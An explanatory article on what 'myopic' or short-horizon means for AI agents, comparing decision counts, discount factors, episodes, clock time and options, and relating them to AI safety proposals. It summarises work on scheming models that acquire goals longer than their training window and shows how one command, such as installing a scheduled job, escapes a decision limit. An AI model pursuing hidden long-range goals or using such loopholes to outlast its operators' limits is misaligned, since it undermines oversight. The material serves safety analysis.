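# How far ahead does a myopic agent look? Decision count, clock time and the reach of consequences

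## What "short horizon" can mean

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out, such as a chess program, a delivery robot or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Most look some distance ahead when they choose. Researchers call an agent *myopic* when that distance is very short, and *depth-limited* when its search covers a fixed number of its own decisions. Myopia usually makes an agent perform worse, but several AI safety proposals recommend it on the reasoning that an agent whose goals concern only the near future has nothing to gain from plotting further ahead.

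People measure an agent's horizon in different units. Some count decisions, some count seconds, and others look at how much of the future counts toward the agent's score. None of these measures determines how long the effects of an action last. For example, a program that makes a single decision in two seconds can leave something running for years.

### Steps, rewards and episodes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, which changes the world and leads to the next observation. Each pass through this loop is a *step*. Each step includes a decision, a point at which the agent chooses an action and could have chosen differently based on what it has observed. This definition doesn't set how long a step lasts, and in correspondence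 chess a single step can take a week.

Along the way the agent collects *rewards*, numbers that score how things went. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more of them in total, and a total needs some rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones. The usual rule multiplies each reward by a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, once for every step that the reward lies in the future:

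G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step and G is the quantity the agent is trained to increase. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives four steps later counts as about 6.6, and one that arrives fifty steps later counts as about 0.05. With γ = 0, only r₁ counts. Suppose an agent can take 3 points now, or nothing now and 10 points two steps later. At γ = 0 it should take the 3, but at γ = 0.9 it should wait, because the later reward is worth 8.1. Waiting becomes the better choice once γ exceeds about 0.55.

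(One trap in the wording: writers on AI safety often say "a discount rate of zero" when they mean γ = 0, so that the future counts for nothing. Economists use the same phrase for the opposite case, in which the future counts in full.)

Training can also limit the horizon by dividing interaction into *episodes*. It treats each episode as one unit, and rewards that come after the episode ends don't count towards the actions taken within it. If the episode in the example ends after one step, the 10 points are left out of the sum, whatever γ is.

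In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, a natural-looking unit such as one game of chess or one conversation with a user, from the *incentivized episode*, the stretch of time over which training actually pushes the model to get results. The two need not match. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update to the model can have depended on anything that happened later. It may be much shorter, but finding out requires looking at the training algorithm. For example, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) seems like a one-step task, but as Carlsmith understands it, training with the standard architecture also rewards computation that helps with later tokens.

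Carlsmith's best evidence comes from a small experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020). Each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, and each day is an episode. An agent trained only on rewards within each episode should take the point. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a method that makes well-rewarded actions more probable, learned to take it. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, was less reliable. In the five runs that Carlsmith reprints, three agents learned to take and two learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignores rewards in later episodes. His explanation is that an agent that usually gives also usually starts its day 10 points up, so its estimate of what giving earns includes points given the day before. The effect seems to need favourable settings, and these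 are toy agents. Still, the result shows that a designer can't guarantee that an agent will learn to maximize only the current day's reward just by defining each day as an episode.

Selection from outside the training loop can also make it unclear where an agent's horizon ends. *Non-myopia stories*, a survey of ways an AI might come to look further ahead than its designers intended, describes a hypothetical group of a hundred stamp-collecting AIs, each rewarded at the end of the day for that day's stamps. Every fifty days, the engineers copy the fifty best performers over the fifty worst. Each reward covers one day, but the copying favours the collectors that did well over all fifty.

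### Several definitions of myopia

The textbook definition measures the horizon in decisions. In the section *Agent Design Space* of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (third edition, 2023), David Poole and Alan Mackworth call the time points an agent considers when it plans *stages*, and they call how far ahead it looks its *planning horizon*. Their finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead, like a doctor who has time for one test and then a treatment. They call an agent greedy or myopic if it looks only one step ahead. Other planners look ahead an unknown but finite number of stages, like a robot on its way to a room, or plan to go on forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot upright. One robot can contain modules of all these kinds.

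This definition doesn't limit time, so the doctor's two stages might take an afternoon or half a year. It also doesn't limit which outcomes matter. An agent can look one stage ahead and still rank the results by what they will be worth in ten years. The corresponding passage in the first edition, *Planning Horizon*, implied otherwise, because it also defined the horizon as how far ahead the agent considers the consequences of its actions. The third edition no longer has that sentence, and the definition is better without it.

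Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2019) instead measures the horizon in questions. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (corrigibility is, roughly, an AI's readiness to let people correct it), he describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question put to it, ignoring long-term consequences. His example is a model that learns to imitate a person who is allowed to consult the model. A far-sighted imitator would have a reason to give that person a blank answer, because a person who has received nothing from the model is easier to predict. A myopic imitator would just imitate as well as it can. But the number of decisions and the time needed to answer a single question vary. "What is two times two?" takes one step, while "find the bug and fix it" may take three hundred commands.

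Richard Ngo, who argued against relying on myopia for safety, defines the learner rather than the finished agent as myopic. He calls a reinforcement learner myopic if training maximises only the reward at the next timestep (γ = 0). He qualifies this for debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue a question at length and learn from the final verdict. The systems learn over many of their own steps, but the reward never includes the debate's effects on the wider world. Ngo therefore counts the method as myopic in "world time" and non-myopic in "agent time".

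In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger apply the same time discount rate of zero to the agent's own aims. They call such an agent *time-limited myopic* and treat it as one member of a wider class. *Non-myopia stories* uses the episode as its unit instead of the step, so a model counts as myopic there if nothing beyond the episode it is being trained on matters to it. A stamp-collecting agent could therefore plan thousands of steps ahead within one episode and still count as myopic. The same survey distinguishes *consequence-blindness* from myopia. A system rewarded for accurate predictions can sometimes do better by steering events towards what it predicted, but a consequence-blind system has no concern for such effects, near or far.

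Some people define the horizon in seconds. Abram Demski, commenting under Hubinger's post, asked "But how short is short enough?" and objected that a system with a one-second horizon would consume all the world's resources in the first half second if that served its goal in the next half. No existing system could do this, but the objection doesn't depend on that. A one-second limit restricts which outcomes count towards the goal, but not how large or permanent the side effects are.

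Readers noticed that these definitions do not match. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the discussion sites where much of this work appeared, one reader looking for a succinct definition said that a post whose title promised one had left them more confused. The post's author replied about five months later that he had been treating myopia as a "focusing object" and that any definition, including his own, was probably too hasty. When the same complaint came up elsewhere, someone responded by quoting Hubinger's sentence next to Ngo's, although one describes how an agent decides and the other describes how a learner is rewarded. Xu and Hubinger themselves say that it is unclear precisely what myopic cognition is.

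### Training that is short-sighted, agents that may not be

Most of the safety arguments depend on the distinction between *myopic training* and *myopic cognition*, which also underlies the Hubinger–Ngo mismatch. Myopic training rewards each step only for its own score. Myopic cognition means that the trained agent disregards later outcomes when it decides. Xu and Hubinger write that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it.

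Carlsmith gives the standard example of how a model's goal can cover a longer period than the one its training rewards, using an episode instead of a single step. Suppose we train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. It could learn the goal "maximise coins in the next ten minutes" or the goal "maximise coins over all time". If both goals lead to the same behaviour during those ten minutes, they earn the same reward, and no update favours the shorter one. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has been running for a few billion years and so cannot have selected for concern about what happens a trillion years from now, yet some people do care about that.

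*Non-myopia stories* offers one reason to think the longer goal is likely and not just possible. "Maximise stamps indefinitely" is a simpler goal than "maximise stamps up until 11:59 pm today" because it needs no end date, and training may favour simple goals. This argument rests on plausibility, and nobody in these discussions backs it with a measurement. It does show that a short training window does not by itself prove that an agent is short-sighted.

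Training with a short window can also produce a system that works towards distant outcomes without any accident, because an immediate reward can contain somebody's forecast of the distant future. *Non-myopia stories*, building on an argument of Ngo's, describes an AI that adds one feature to a codebase per episode. A programmer scores each feature at once by guessing how many new users it will bring the company. If the AI learns to make the same guess and picks features accordingly, it will score well, and training with a one-feature window will have produced a system that works towards long-term user growth. Some designers want this arrangement. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately combine short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward.

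### Four horizons

Much of the confusion clears up once the different lengths have separate names.

- The *decision-step horizon* is the number of its own successive decisions that an agent plans or is optimised over. Poole and Mackworth's planning horizon is of this kind, and so is Ngo's γ = 0, which sets it to one.
- The *plan duration* is the clock time from the first decision in a plan to the end of its last action. Packing many simple actions into one unit, a macro-action, can lengthen it without adding a single decision.
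- The *consequence horizon* is how far into the future an action still makes a difference to the world above some stated threshold, whether or not the agent cares. The threshold matters, since almost any action leaves some trace for good.
- The *objective horizon* is how far into the future outcomes can still change the score that the agent maximises.

The fourth is needed because the first three leave out what the agent is trying to bring about. *Open Problems with Myopia* has an example that shows this. An agent can press a button that earns it 1 point in this episode and loses it 10 in the next. Pressing takes one decision and a moment's time, and its effect reaches into the next episode, but these facts don't settle whether a reward-maximising agent will press. If the objective horizon ends with the episode, pressing is worth +1 and the agent presses. If the objective horizon includes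 the next episode, pressing is worth −9 and the agent doesn't press. The consequence horizon is the same in both cases, because pressing would lose the 10 points either way.

Forecasts make the objective horizon hard to define. When the programmer scores a feature today by guessing next year's users, next year's actual users cannot change the score. Carlsmith has the same difficulty with his incentivized episode and counts only consequences that have actually happened by the time of the update. By that convention, the AI's objective horizon is short. But he warns that forecasts can produce long-horizon optimisers even after short episodes, because an agent that wants a high score from a forecaster has to work out what the forecaster expects.

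The evaluation organisation METR publishes a better-known number with a similar name, the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. It is none of the four above, and METR (2026) stresses that it is not how long an AI can work independently.

### An agent with five decisions

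Suppose a software agent runs commands on a company's server, and its operators have limited it to five decisions per task. Here are three things it might do within that limit.

| What the agent does | Decisions used | Plan duration | Consequence horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues five two-second commands that list files | 5 | 10 seconds | Seconds, apart from a line in a log |
| Runs five one-hour scripts, one after another | 5 | 5 hours | As long as anyone uses the output |
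| Installs a scheduled job with one two-second command | 1 | 2 seconds | At least until someone removes the job |

The scripts take 1,800 times as long as the file listings for the same number of decisions. The scheduled job uses the fewest decisions and the least time of the three, but its effects may well last longest. If it runs every hour and nobody checks it for a year, it will run 8,760 times without any further decision by the agent.

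The plan durations depend on the convention that an action ends when the agent can decide again. The installation therefore ends after two seconds, and whatever the job does afterwards is a consequence. If the agent started all five scripts in the background instead of waiting for each to finish, issuing the commands might take ten seconds. The hours of computation would then count toward the consequence horizon rather than the plan duration, even though the scripts were the same.

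The table has no column for the objective horizon because the commands do not determine it. If an engineer grades the agent's work as soon as the agent stops, the objective horizon ends within seconds of the installation, and the job's later runs do not affect the grade. If the grade is instead the amount of free disk space thirty days later, the agent still has five decisions and may choose the same two-second command, but it now has a reason to care what the job does all month. If the job works well for thirty days and then fills the disk in the seventh week, neither grade will reflect the failure.

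## Converting steps into clock time

People who design agents usually state a horizon in steps, while people who supervise them go by the clock. If every step lasts the same time d, N decisions last N × d, so sixty decisions at two seconds each last two minutes. A time limit T allows T/d decisions. Park, Kim and Kim (2021) point out in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* that this number grows without bound as steps get shorter, so training on the same number of episodes takes more and more data.

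A discount factor takes more work, because it thins out the future gradually and has no last step.

### From a discount factor to a number of steps

Suppose an agent earns 1 point at every step, forever. Its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the total is 100, as if the agent had counted the first 100 steps in full and ignored the rest. We call 1/(1 − γ) the *effective horizon* in steps.

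The horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps is only a rule of thumb. At γ = 0.99, it gives 100 steps, but a reward that far away still has 37% of its full weight. The half-life, the distance at which a reward counts half, is 69 steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that covers all but a chosen fraction of the total weight. Covering 99% takes 459 steps.

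*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* interprets γ more concretely, as the agent's chance of surviving each step. An agent with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step lasts 100 steps on average, so discounting at 0.99 makes sense.

The same agent can sound more or less far-sighted depending on the measure used. While training a system to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which it described as a change in half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead multiplies the effective horizon by the length of a step, 0.133 seconds, which gives 67 seconds and about seven and a half minutes for the same two factors. The paper's experiments started from an agent with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate rose up to the longest horizons tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though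 with diminishing returns.

### What shorter steps do to a discount factor

If each step lasts d, the effective horizon in clock time is d/(1 − γ). Changing the step length without changing γ therefore changes how far ahead the agent looks.

| Step length | γ per step | Horizon in steps | Horizon in clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.99 | 100 | 100 seconds |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.99 | 100 | 1 second |
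| 0.01 seconds | 0.9999 | 10,000 | 100 seconds |
| 1 week | 0.99 | 100 | Nearly 2 years |

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) distinguishes *algorithmic time*, the number of steps taken, from *physical time*, which passes in the agent's environment. If γ stays constant as the step length d approaches zero, the horizon stays at 1/(1 − γ) in algorithmic time but shrinks to zero in physical time. With γ fixed, an agent that acts more frequently is therefore more short-sighted in physical time.

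Their correction is to fix γ per unit of physical time, say per second, and to use γ^d for a step of length d. An agent with hundredth-second steps then multiplies by γ^0.01 a hundred times each second, which gives the same discount, γ, as a single one-second step. For γ = 0.99, the factor per hundredth-second step is about 0.9999, and the horizon is about 9,950 steps, or 99.5 seconds.

Tallec and colleagues also multiply each reward by d, the length of a step. Without this scaling, an agent that collects a reward at every step would earn a hundred times as much per second if its designers made the steps a hundred times shorter.

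Because of this scaling, a low γ is not good evidence of a short horizon in time. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, trained controllers for a simulated engine in which detonation waves run around a ring-shaped chamber. They held the physical horizon at T by setting γ = 1 − d/T. With T at 10 of the model's time units, steps of 0.25 units call for γ = 0.975, and steps of 8 units call for γ = 0.2. The second controller looks nearly myopic if one goes by γ alone, but both have a horizon of 10 units. (This rule and the power rule nearly agree for short steps. For the eight-unit step, starting from 0.9 per unit, the power rule would give γ = 0.43 and a horizon of 14 units.)

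Learning gets harder as steps get shorter, even if the horizon stays constant in seconds. An agent that looks 100 seconds ahead in hundredth-second steps has to work out which of some 10,000 decisions led to a reward. Each decision also matters less, because its action lasts only a hundredth of a second. Tallec and colleagues prove that, as steps shrink to zero, the value of taking any particular action approaches the value of the current state. Q-learning chooses actions by comparing their values, so in this limit it can't tell which action is better, even if γ is corrected for the step length.

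In *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2023) tested the power rule on a simulated reaching arm, starting from γ = 0.99 at 16-millisecond steps. The rule helped when they lengthened the steps and hurt when they shortened them. For one of their two algorithms, the best factor at 16 milliseconds was about 0.851, a horizon of a tenth of a second. On a balancing task it was 0.9987, or about 12 seconds. In both tasks they wanted the highest undiscounted score over the whole episode and used γ only to help training, so one can't infer the designers' aims from the discount factor in a training script.

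### Hard cutoffs and smooth discounting

An episode that ends after 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 both give a horizon of about 100 steps, but they treat large late rewards differently. A reward at step 101 counts for nothing under the cutoff, whatever its size. With the discount factor, a reward 500 steps away still has a weight of 0.0066, so 1,000 points at that distance are worth 6.6 points now, more than an immediate reward of 5. At 1,000 steps, it takes about 23,000 points to equal 1 point now.

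How much this matters depends on how large rewards can get. If the reward per step has a maximum, then at γ = 0.99 the discounted rewards from all steps 1,000 or more ahead add up to less than half a percent of one maximum reward, and a designer can safely ignore them. If rewards have no maximum, smooth discounting sets no time after which outcomes stop mattering to the agent. Its objective horizon then depends on a threshold, as the consequence horizon does.

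A cutoff can be fixed in time or move with the agent. The end of an episode is fixed, so an agent 90 seconds into a 100-second episode has ten seconds left to care about. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) calls this a fixed lifetime and contrasts it with a constant horizon, under which the agent always cares about the next H steps, including the present one. An agent with a constant horizon can repeatedly change its plans.

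For example, suppose H is 2 and a prize starts at 1 point and grows by 1 point for every step the agent leaves it alone. Taking a prize of n points now earns n, and taking it at the next step earns n + 1, so the agent plans to wait one step. At the next step it makes the same comparison and waits again, so it never takes the prize. An agent that discounts at γ = 0.9 takes the prize by the time it reaches 10 points, because 11 points one step later are worth only 9.9. *Time Consistent Discounting* also uses an agent with a two-step window as its example of the worst behaviour that inconsistent discounting can cause, and adds that people use agents with constant horizons for all kinds of problems.

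A fixed cutoff avoids this trouble but requires the agent to know the time. A thirty-second investment may be worth making with a minute left but not with ten seconds left. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) makes the general point that an agent needs the passage of time in its description of the situation to optimise correctly under a discounting rule. Geometric discounting, which uses a constant γ, is an exception. Each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion, so the agent can choose well without a clock.

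### Steps of different lengths

For many agents d isn't constant. The server agent, for example, runs both two-second commands and hour-long scripts. The duration of a plan is then the sum of the durations of its steps. The designer can still discount by clock time by raising γ to the power of the elapsed time.

De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a mismatch that remains after this correction. The standard formula for the return discounts each reward as if it arrived at the start of its step, although it usually arrives at the end. The first reward therefore gets a weight of 1, whereas in continuous time a reward that arrives after d seconds has a weight of γ^d. De Asis and Sutton start discounting one step earlier, so the first reward gets the weight γ^d₁ and the second gets γ^(d₁+d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the lengths of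 the first two steps in seconds.

The correction can change an agent's decisions only when steps differ in length, because with equal steps it multiplies every return by the same number. Suppose γ is 0.99 per second and an agent can choose between a single reward of 10 points after a one-second step and a single reward of 11 points after a one-minute step. The standard formula discounts neither reward, so the agent chooses the 11 points. The corrected formula reduces the rewards to 9.9 and 6.0 points, which makes the shorter step the better choice. De Asis and Sutton tested both formulas on a simulated servo motor with irregular steps. After they tuned both, the corrected version never did worse, and its advantage grew with the average step length.

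The value γ = 0, which Ngo and others use to define myopia, is an exception. At γ = 0 the corrected return is zero for every action, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The standard return counts the first reward in full, however long the agent waits for it. The power rule can't convert this one-step horizon into a fixed number of seconds, since zero raised to any positive power is zero.

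### Waiting

An agent's longest steps are often those it spends waiting. If it can choose to wait until tomorrow, or until somebody answers an email, a single decision can take any amount of time, so limiting the number of decisions does not limit the clock time they cover.

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending-machine business for up to 2,000 messages. Most tools moved the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and one let the model wait for the next day. If every message had been a five-minute action, a run would have ended within a week. OpenAI's o3-mini reached day 222, partly because there were periods when it only waited for the next day. The successor benchmark limits simulated time instead of messages, and each model runs for a simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

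A time limit caps the number of decisions only if steps have a minimum length. Using a decision limit to cap time requires a maximum step length instead. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), where agents trade in a simulated coffee market for 90 days, each market command takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day. An agent can therefore issue at most 20 commands a day, or 1,800 in a full run, and one that always waits for the next day needs only about 90 decisions. But reading and writing notes takes no simulated time, so the 90-day limit doesn't cap how often an agent can do either.

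The number of decisions an agent makes while waiting depends on the software around it. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026), in *The Agent Board*, describe their company's system, in which an agent can end its turn and have a message wake it when something happens. In a small simulated trial, an agent needed about three calls to the language model to see a job through, whether the job took ten minutes or 24 hours. A plain script that called the agent when the job ended needed only two. An agent that checked every 15 minutes would have to check 96 times in 24 hours. A cap of ten checks would stop that agent after two and a half hours, but an agent woken by a message could finish the 24-hour job within a cap of ten model calls. The trial used a trivial task and one small model, but the number of calls doesn't grow with the length of the wait because the agent makes none while it sleeps.

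Discounting per step also means that a long wait can reduce a reward's value very little. If γ is 0.99 per step, 10 points after a single year-long wait are worth 9.9. If γ is 0.99 per day, they are worth about 0.26. An agent that discounts per step therefore has almost no reason to prefer a reward this afternoon to a slightly larger one next year, if it can wait in a single step.

Park and colleagues describe earlier controllers that choose both an action and how many times to repeat it, which sets the action's duration. This requires fewer decisions, but the agent can't react if something unexpected happens during the repetitions. Their own method repeats an action until the situation has changed by more than an amount the agent chose beforehand, so the number of decisions per minute depends on how quickly the situation changes.

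### Faster agents

A faster agent takes less time per step, so it can make more decisions within a time limit and reaches a decision limit sooner. An agent that needs one second per decision can make 60 decisions in a minute, and an agent ten times as fast can make 600. Under a limit of 60 decisions, the first agent runs for a minute and the second for six seconds. Even a one-second limit gives an agent that decides a thousand times a second a thousand chances to observe and adjust, and more opportunity than a slower agent has to gather resources and then use them.

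If γ stays the same, an agent with shorter steps looks less far ahead in time. Halving the Dota 2 agent's step length without changing its discount factor would have cut its horizon from 180 seconds to 90.

Faster thinking shortens only part of a step, however. Suppose an agent thinks for ten seconds and then runs a command that takes fifty. If it thinks ten times as fast, the step shrinks from 60 seconds to 51, and it makes about 70 decisions an hour instead of 60. If the command took an hour, the difference would be negligible.

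In some settings the agent's speed does not affect the conversion, because nothing happens until it moves. A correspondence chess player who decides instantly gets no extra moves. Similarly, in Vending-Bench each tool call advances the simulated clock by a set amount, however long the model took to choose it. Most of Backlund and Petersson's runs took five to ten real hours. A faster model would finish sooner but get no more decisions per simulated day.

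## Plans with few decisions that cover a long time

Waiting makes a single decision last a long time, but the agent gets nothing done meanwhile. An agent can also choose a whole course of action at once, such as driving to the airport, and then carry out hundreds of smaller actions without using its planner again. The planner is the part of the agent that looks ahead, and if it chooses among whole courses of action, it needs very few decisions to cover a long time.

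The simplest way to make one decision cover more time is to use a macro-action, a sequence of simpler actions chosen as a unit. Suppose a planner plans three decisions ahead. If each action lasts a minute, its plans cover three minutes. If its designers give it hour-long macro-actions instead, its plans cover three hours with the same search depth.

Units can also contain other units. Suppose each top-level action consists of ten sub-actions, each sub-action consists of ten smaller ones, and each of those consists of ten primitive steps, which aren't divided further. One top-level action then contains 1,000 primitive steps, so a plan of depth 3 covers 3,000, or 50 minutes at one second per step. At the same depth, a planner that chose every primitive step separately would cover only three seconds.

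A brute-force search could never cover 3,000 steps one at a time. With four choices at each point, there are 64 plans of depth 3, but the number of sequences of 3,000 primitive steps has more than 1,800 digits. Planning in larger units also helps with accuracy. An agent that plans by predicting the result of each action makes a small error each time, and the errors accumulate. Models of longer behaviours cover the same horizon with fewer predictions, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of such methods.

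### Options

A fixed sequence of actions fails as soon as something unexpected happens. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, therefore proposed a more flexible unit, the *option*. An option has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the agent may start it
- a *policy*, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a *termination condition*, which gives the probability that it stops in each state.

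In their example of opening a door, the agent can start the option only where there is a door. Following the option's policy, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. If its hand slips, it can try again under the same policy. The option ends when the door is open.

A primitive action is then an option that always stops after one step. Sutton and colleagues call a fixed sequence of primitive actions a classical macro-operator. Options can also choose among other options, which produces the nested levels described above. An option can have a timeout, so that it stops after a certain period even if it hasn't succeeded. A designer could use the timeout to limit how long one decision can keep an agent busy.

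Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a *Markov decision process*, in which every action takes one time step and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Options take varying numbers of steps, so they need a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which the model of an action has to predict both when the action will end and where it will leave the agent. Sutton and colleagues show that a Markov decision process becomes a semi-Markov one when any fixed set of options is added and each option runs to its end. Standard planning methods therefore work on options much as they do on single actions, and a planner that measures depth in choices counts each option once.

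The researchers demonstrate the effect in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent moves one cell at a time, and a third of its moves go in the wrong direction. Each pass of the planner extends its estimates one choice further back from the goal. When the planner could use only single moves, two passes gave values to cells within two moves of the goal and left most of the grid at zero. Then the researchers added options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. With these, two passes gave accurate values and the best choice for every cell.

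Sutton and colleagues say this was a favourable case because the goal was in a hallway. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never finish the task. A planner with both hallway options and single moves still had nearly correct values for the whole grid by the fourth pass. With single moves alone, it would by then have covered only the cells within three steps of the goal.

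### A menu with one item

How much a single decision can achieve depends on the agent's options. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest set of options that lets a planner finish within a given number of passes. They note that the problem is trivial if any option is allowed, because the best choice is an option whose policy already solves the whole task. A planner with that option needs to make only one decision.

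They therefore restricted themselves to options that start in one particular state and end in another. Even then, they proved that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for large problems. Their analysis also leaves out the computation needed to work out what each option does. But someone can do all this computation before the agent starts planning, so a limit on planning depth doesn't restrict it. A depth limit of one restricts an agent only if something else restricts what one action may contain. The same is true of safety methods that optimise one step at a time, such as MONA.

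Long options also have drawbacks. An agent that can choose only from a fixed set of options may miss the best course of action, which always exists as a sequence of primitive steps. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors fails at a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Too many options can also slow planning, because the planner has more to consider at every choice.

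### Discounting across an option

An option takes time, so a planner has to decide how much to discount whatever comes after it. The standard equation for the value of choosing option *o* in state *s* is

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

Here k is the number of primitive steps the option takes, s′ is the state in which it ends, and V(s′) is the value of everything that follows. E is the average over possible outcomes. The equation discounts the rewards step by step while the option runs, then multiplies V(s′) by γ once for each of the k steps.

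Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can choose between two options that earn nothing while they run. One takes five steps and leads to a state worth 10 points, and the other takes one step and leads to a state worth 7. The equation gives the long option a value of 0.9⁵ × 10, or 5.9, and the short one 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, so the agent takes the short one. If the designers had instead applied γ once per decision, the long option would have been worth 9 and the agent would have taken it.

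The gap grows quickly with longer options. With γ = 0.99 and options of 100 steps each, a reward three options away has a weight of 0.99³, about 0.97, if the agent discounts per decision, and 0.99³⁰⁰, about 0.05, if it discounts per primitive step. The effective horizon is 100 decisions, or 10,000 primitive steps, in the first case and 100 primitive steps in the second.

Adding macro-actions therefore doesn't change how far ahead an agent looks if it discounts by elapsed time, but it does if the agent's horizon counts decisions. In the four-rooms example, the researchers discounted at 0.9 per move, so a cell ten moves from the goal is worth at most 0.35 of the goal's value, whether the planner uses options or single moves. The hallway options helped the planner find that value sooner but didn't make a distant goal more attractive.

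A hard cutoff works the same way. In Sutton and colleagues' framework, any running option stops when the episode ends. Longer options can extend an episode limited to 100 choices of option, but not one limited to 100 primitive steps.

This protection has two limits. First, the exponent k counts primitive steps, so it tracks clock time only if those steps have equal length. Second, discounting reduces the weight of later outcomes but doesn't limit how long the agent stays busy. At γ = 0.99, an option that earns 10 points on its first step and then runs for another 10,000 steps is worth about 10 points if all later rewards are zero. An agent with no better choice will start it, even though its objective horizon is only about 100 steps.

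### Whose decisions count

Suppose a robot's planner chooses the option "open the door", and the option's policy then adjusts the grip 200 times. The planner has made one decision, but the robot as a whole has made about 200, because each adjustment depended on what it had just observed. Both counts are correct, so saying that an agent "makes few decisions" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which count they mean.

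A fixed script is a simpler case, because a list of twelve commands runs in the same order whatever the commands turn up and so contains no further decisions once it has started. A script that deletes a file only if it is more than 30 days old is harder to classify. If we count the robot's grip adjustments as decisions, we should also count the script's choices about which files to delete. Someone wrote the script's rule in advance, and nothing deliberates when the script applies it, but an option's policy is also a rule that exists before the option starts.

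The number of decisions can vary widely for the same plan. The nested plan has three top-level actions and 3,000 primitive steps. If every level reacts to what it observes, the system makes 3 choices at the top, 30 at the next level, then 300 and 3,000, for a total of 3,333. If the three top-level actions are fixed scripts, it makes only 3. The plan takes equally long in both cases, but only the reactive system can work around obstacles.

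In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) train an agent to make fewer decisions by penalizing it by η each time it switches options. They assume that choosing an option takes a lot of computation and following one takes little. The average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η, where κ is the probability that the option continues after each step. If an option always stops after one step, the penalty is η per step. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, options last 20 steps on average and the penalty per step falls to about 6% of η.

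They tested this on four Atari games. The agents soon learned to end every option after a single step unless the penalty was applied, which made options last longer. In Amidar, where the player moves through a maze-like grid, the penalised agent mostly kept one option going until it reached an intersection. In all four games, the best penalty gave a higher score than no penalty, although some penalties gave much lower scores. The result is a warning to anyone hoping to limit an agent by penalising the number of its decisions, because the penalty led these agents to make each decision cover more steps, as the researchers intended.

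The lowest level of action can also be arbitrary. In their agents, each "single" action repeated the same move four times, so even a one-step option was a small macro-action.

Harb and colleagues apply a second discount factor, λ, to the costs of future thinking. With λ = 0, the agent considers only the cost of its next switch, but it still values game rewards far ahead, discounted at the usual γ. One of an agent's discount factors can therefore be zero without making the agent myopic about game rewards.

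The number of decisions in a plan can also differ from the number the agent makes while carrying it out. Sutton and colleagues describe an agent that crosses an open area using seven landmarks, with one option for travelling to each. If it follows every option to the end, the trip takes 600 steps. If it can reconsider at each step and switch whenever another option looks better, it cuts the corners and arrives in 474 steps, compared with 425 for the best possible route. The options in its plan are as long as before, but it can now change course at every step.

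Such an agent can plan as far ahead as large units allow while keeping the flexibility of small ones. Its plan is only a few choices deep, but a log of its behaviour would show hundreds of decisions. One cannot tell from either number how far ahead it planned in clock time.

### Two horizons in a factory controller

Control engineers who use *model predictive control* have long set the number of planned actions separately from the length of the forecast. The method uses a model of a process, such as a distillation column in an oil refinery, to predict how changes to its inputs will affect its outputs. *Model Predictive Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Process Dynamics and Control* (Seborg and colleagues, 2011), cites a survey that counted more than 4,500 applications of the method by the end of 1999.

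At regular intervals, the controller calculates a sequence of M changes to the input and evaluates them by their predicted results over the next P intervals. M is the *control horizon* and P is the *prediction horizon*. After the M changes, the plan keeps the input constant for the rest of the prediction. MathWorks, which makes software for designing such controllers, suggests a control horizon of 10 to 20% of the prediction horizon, and at least two or three changes. For a prediction horizon of 20 intervals, that means two to four changes. M can be 1, although MathWorks warns in a video that this may not give the best possible manoeuvre.

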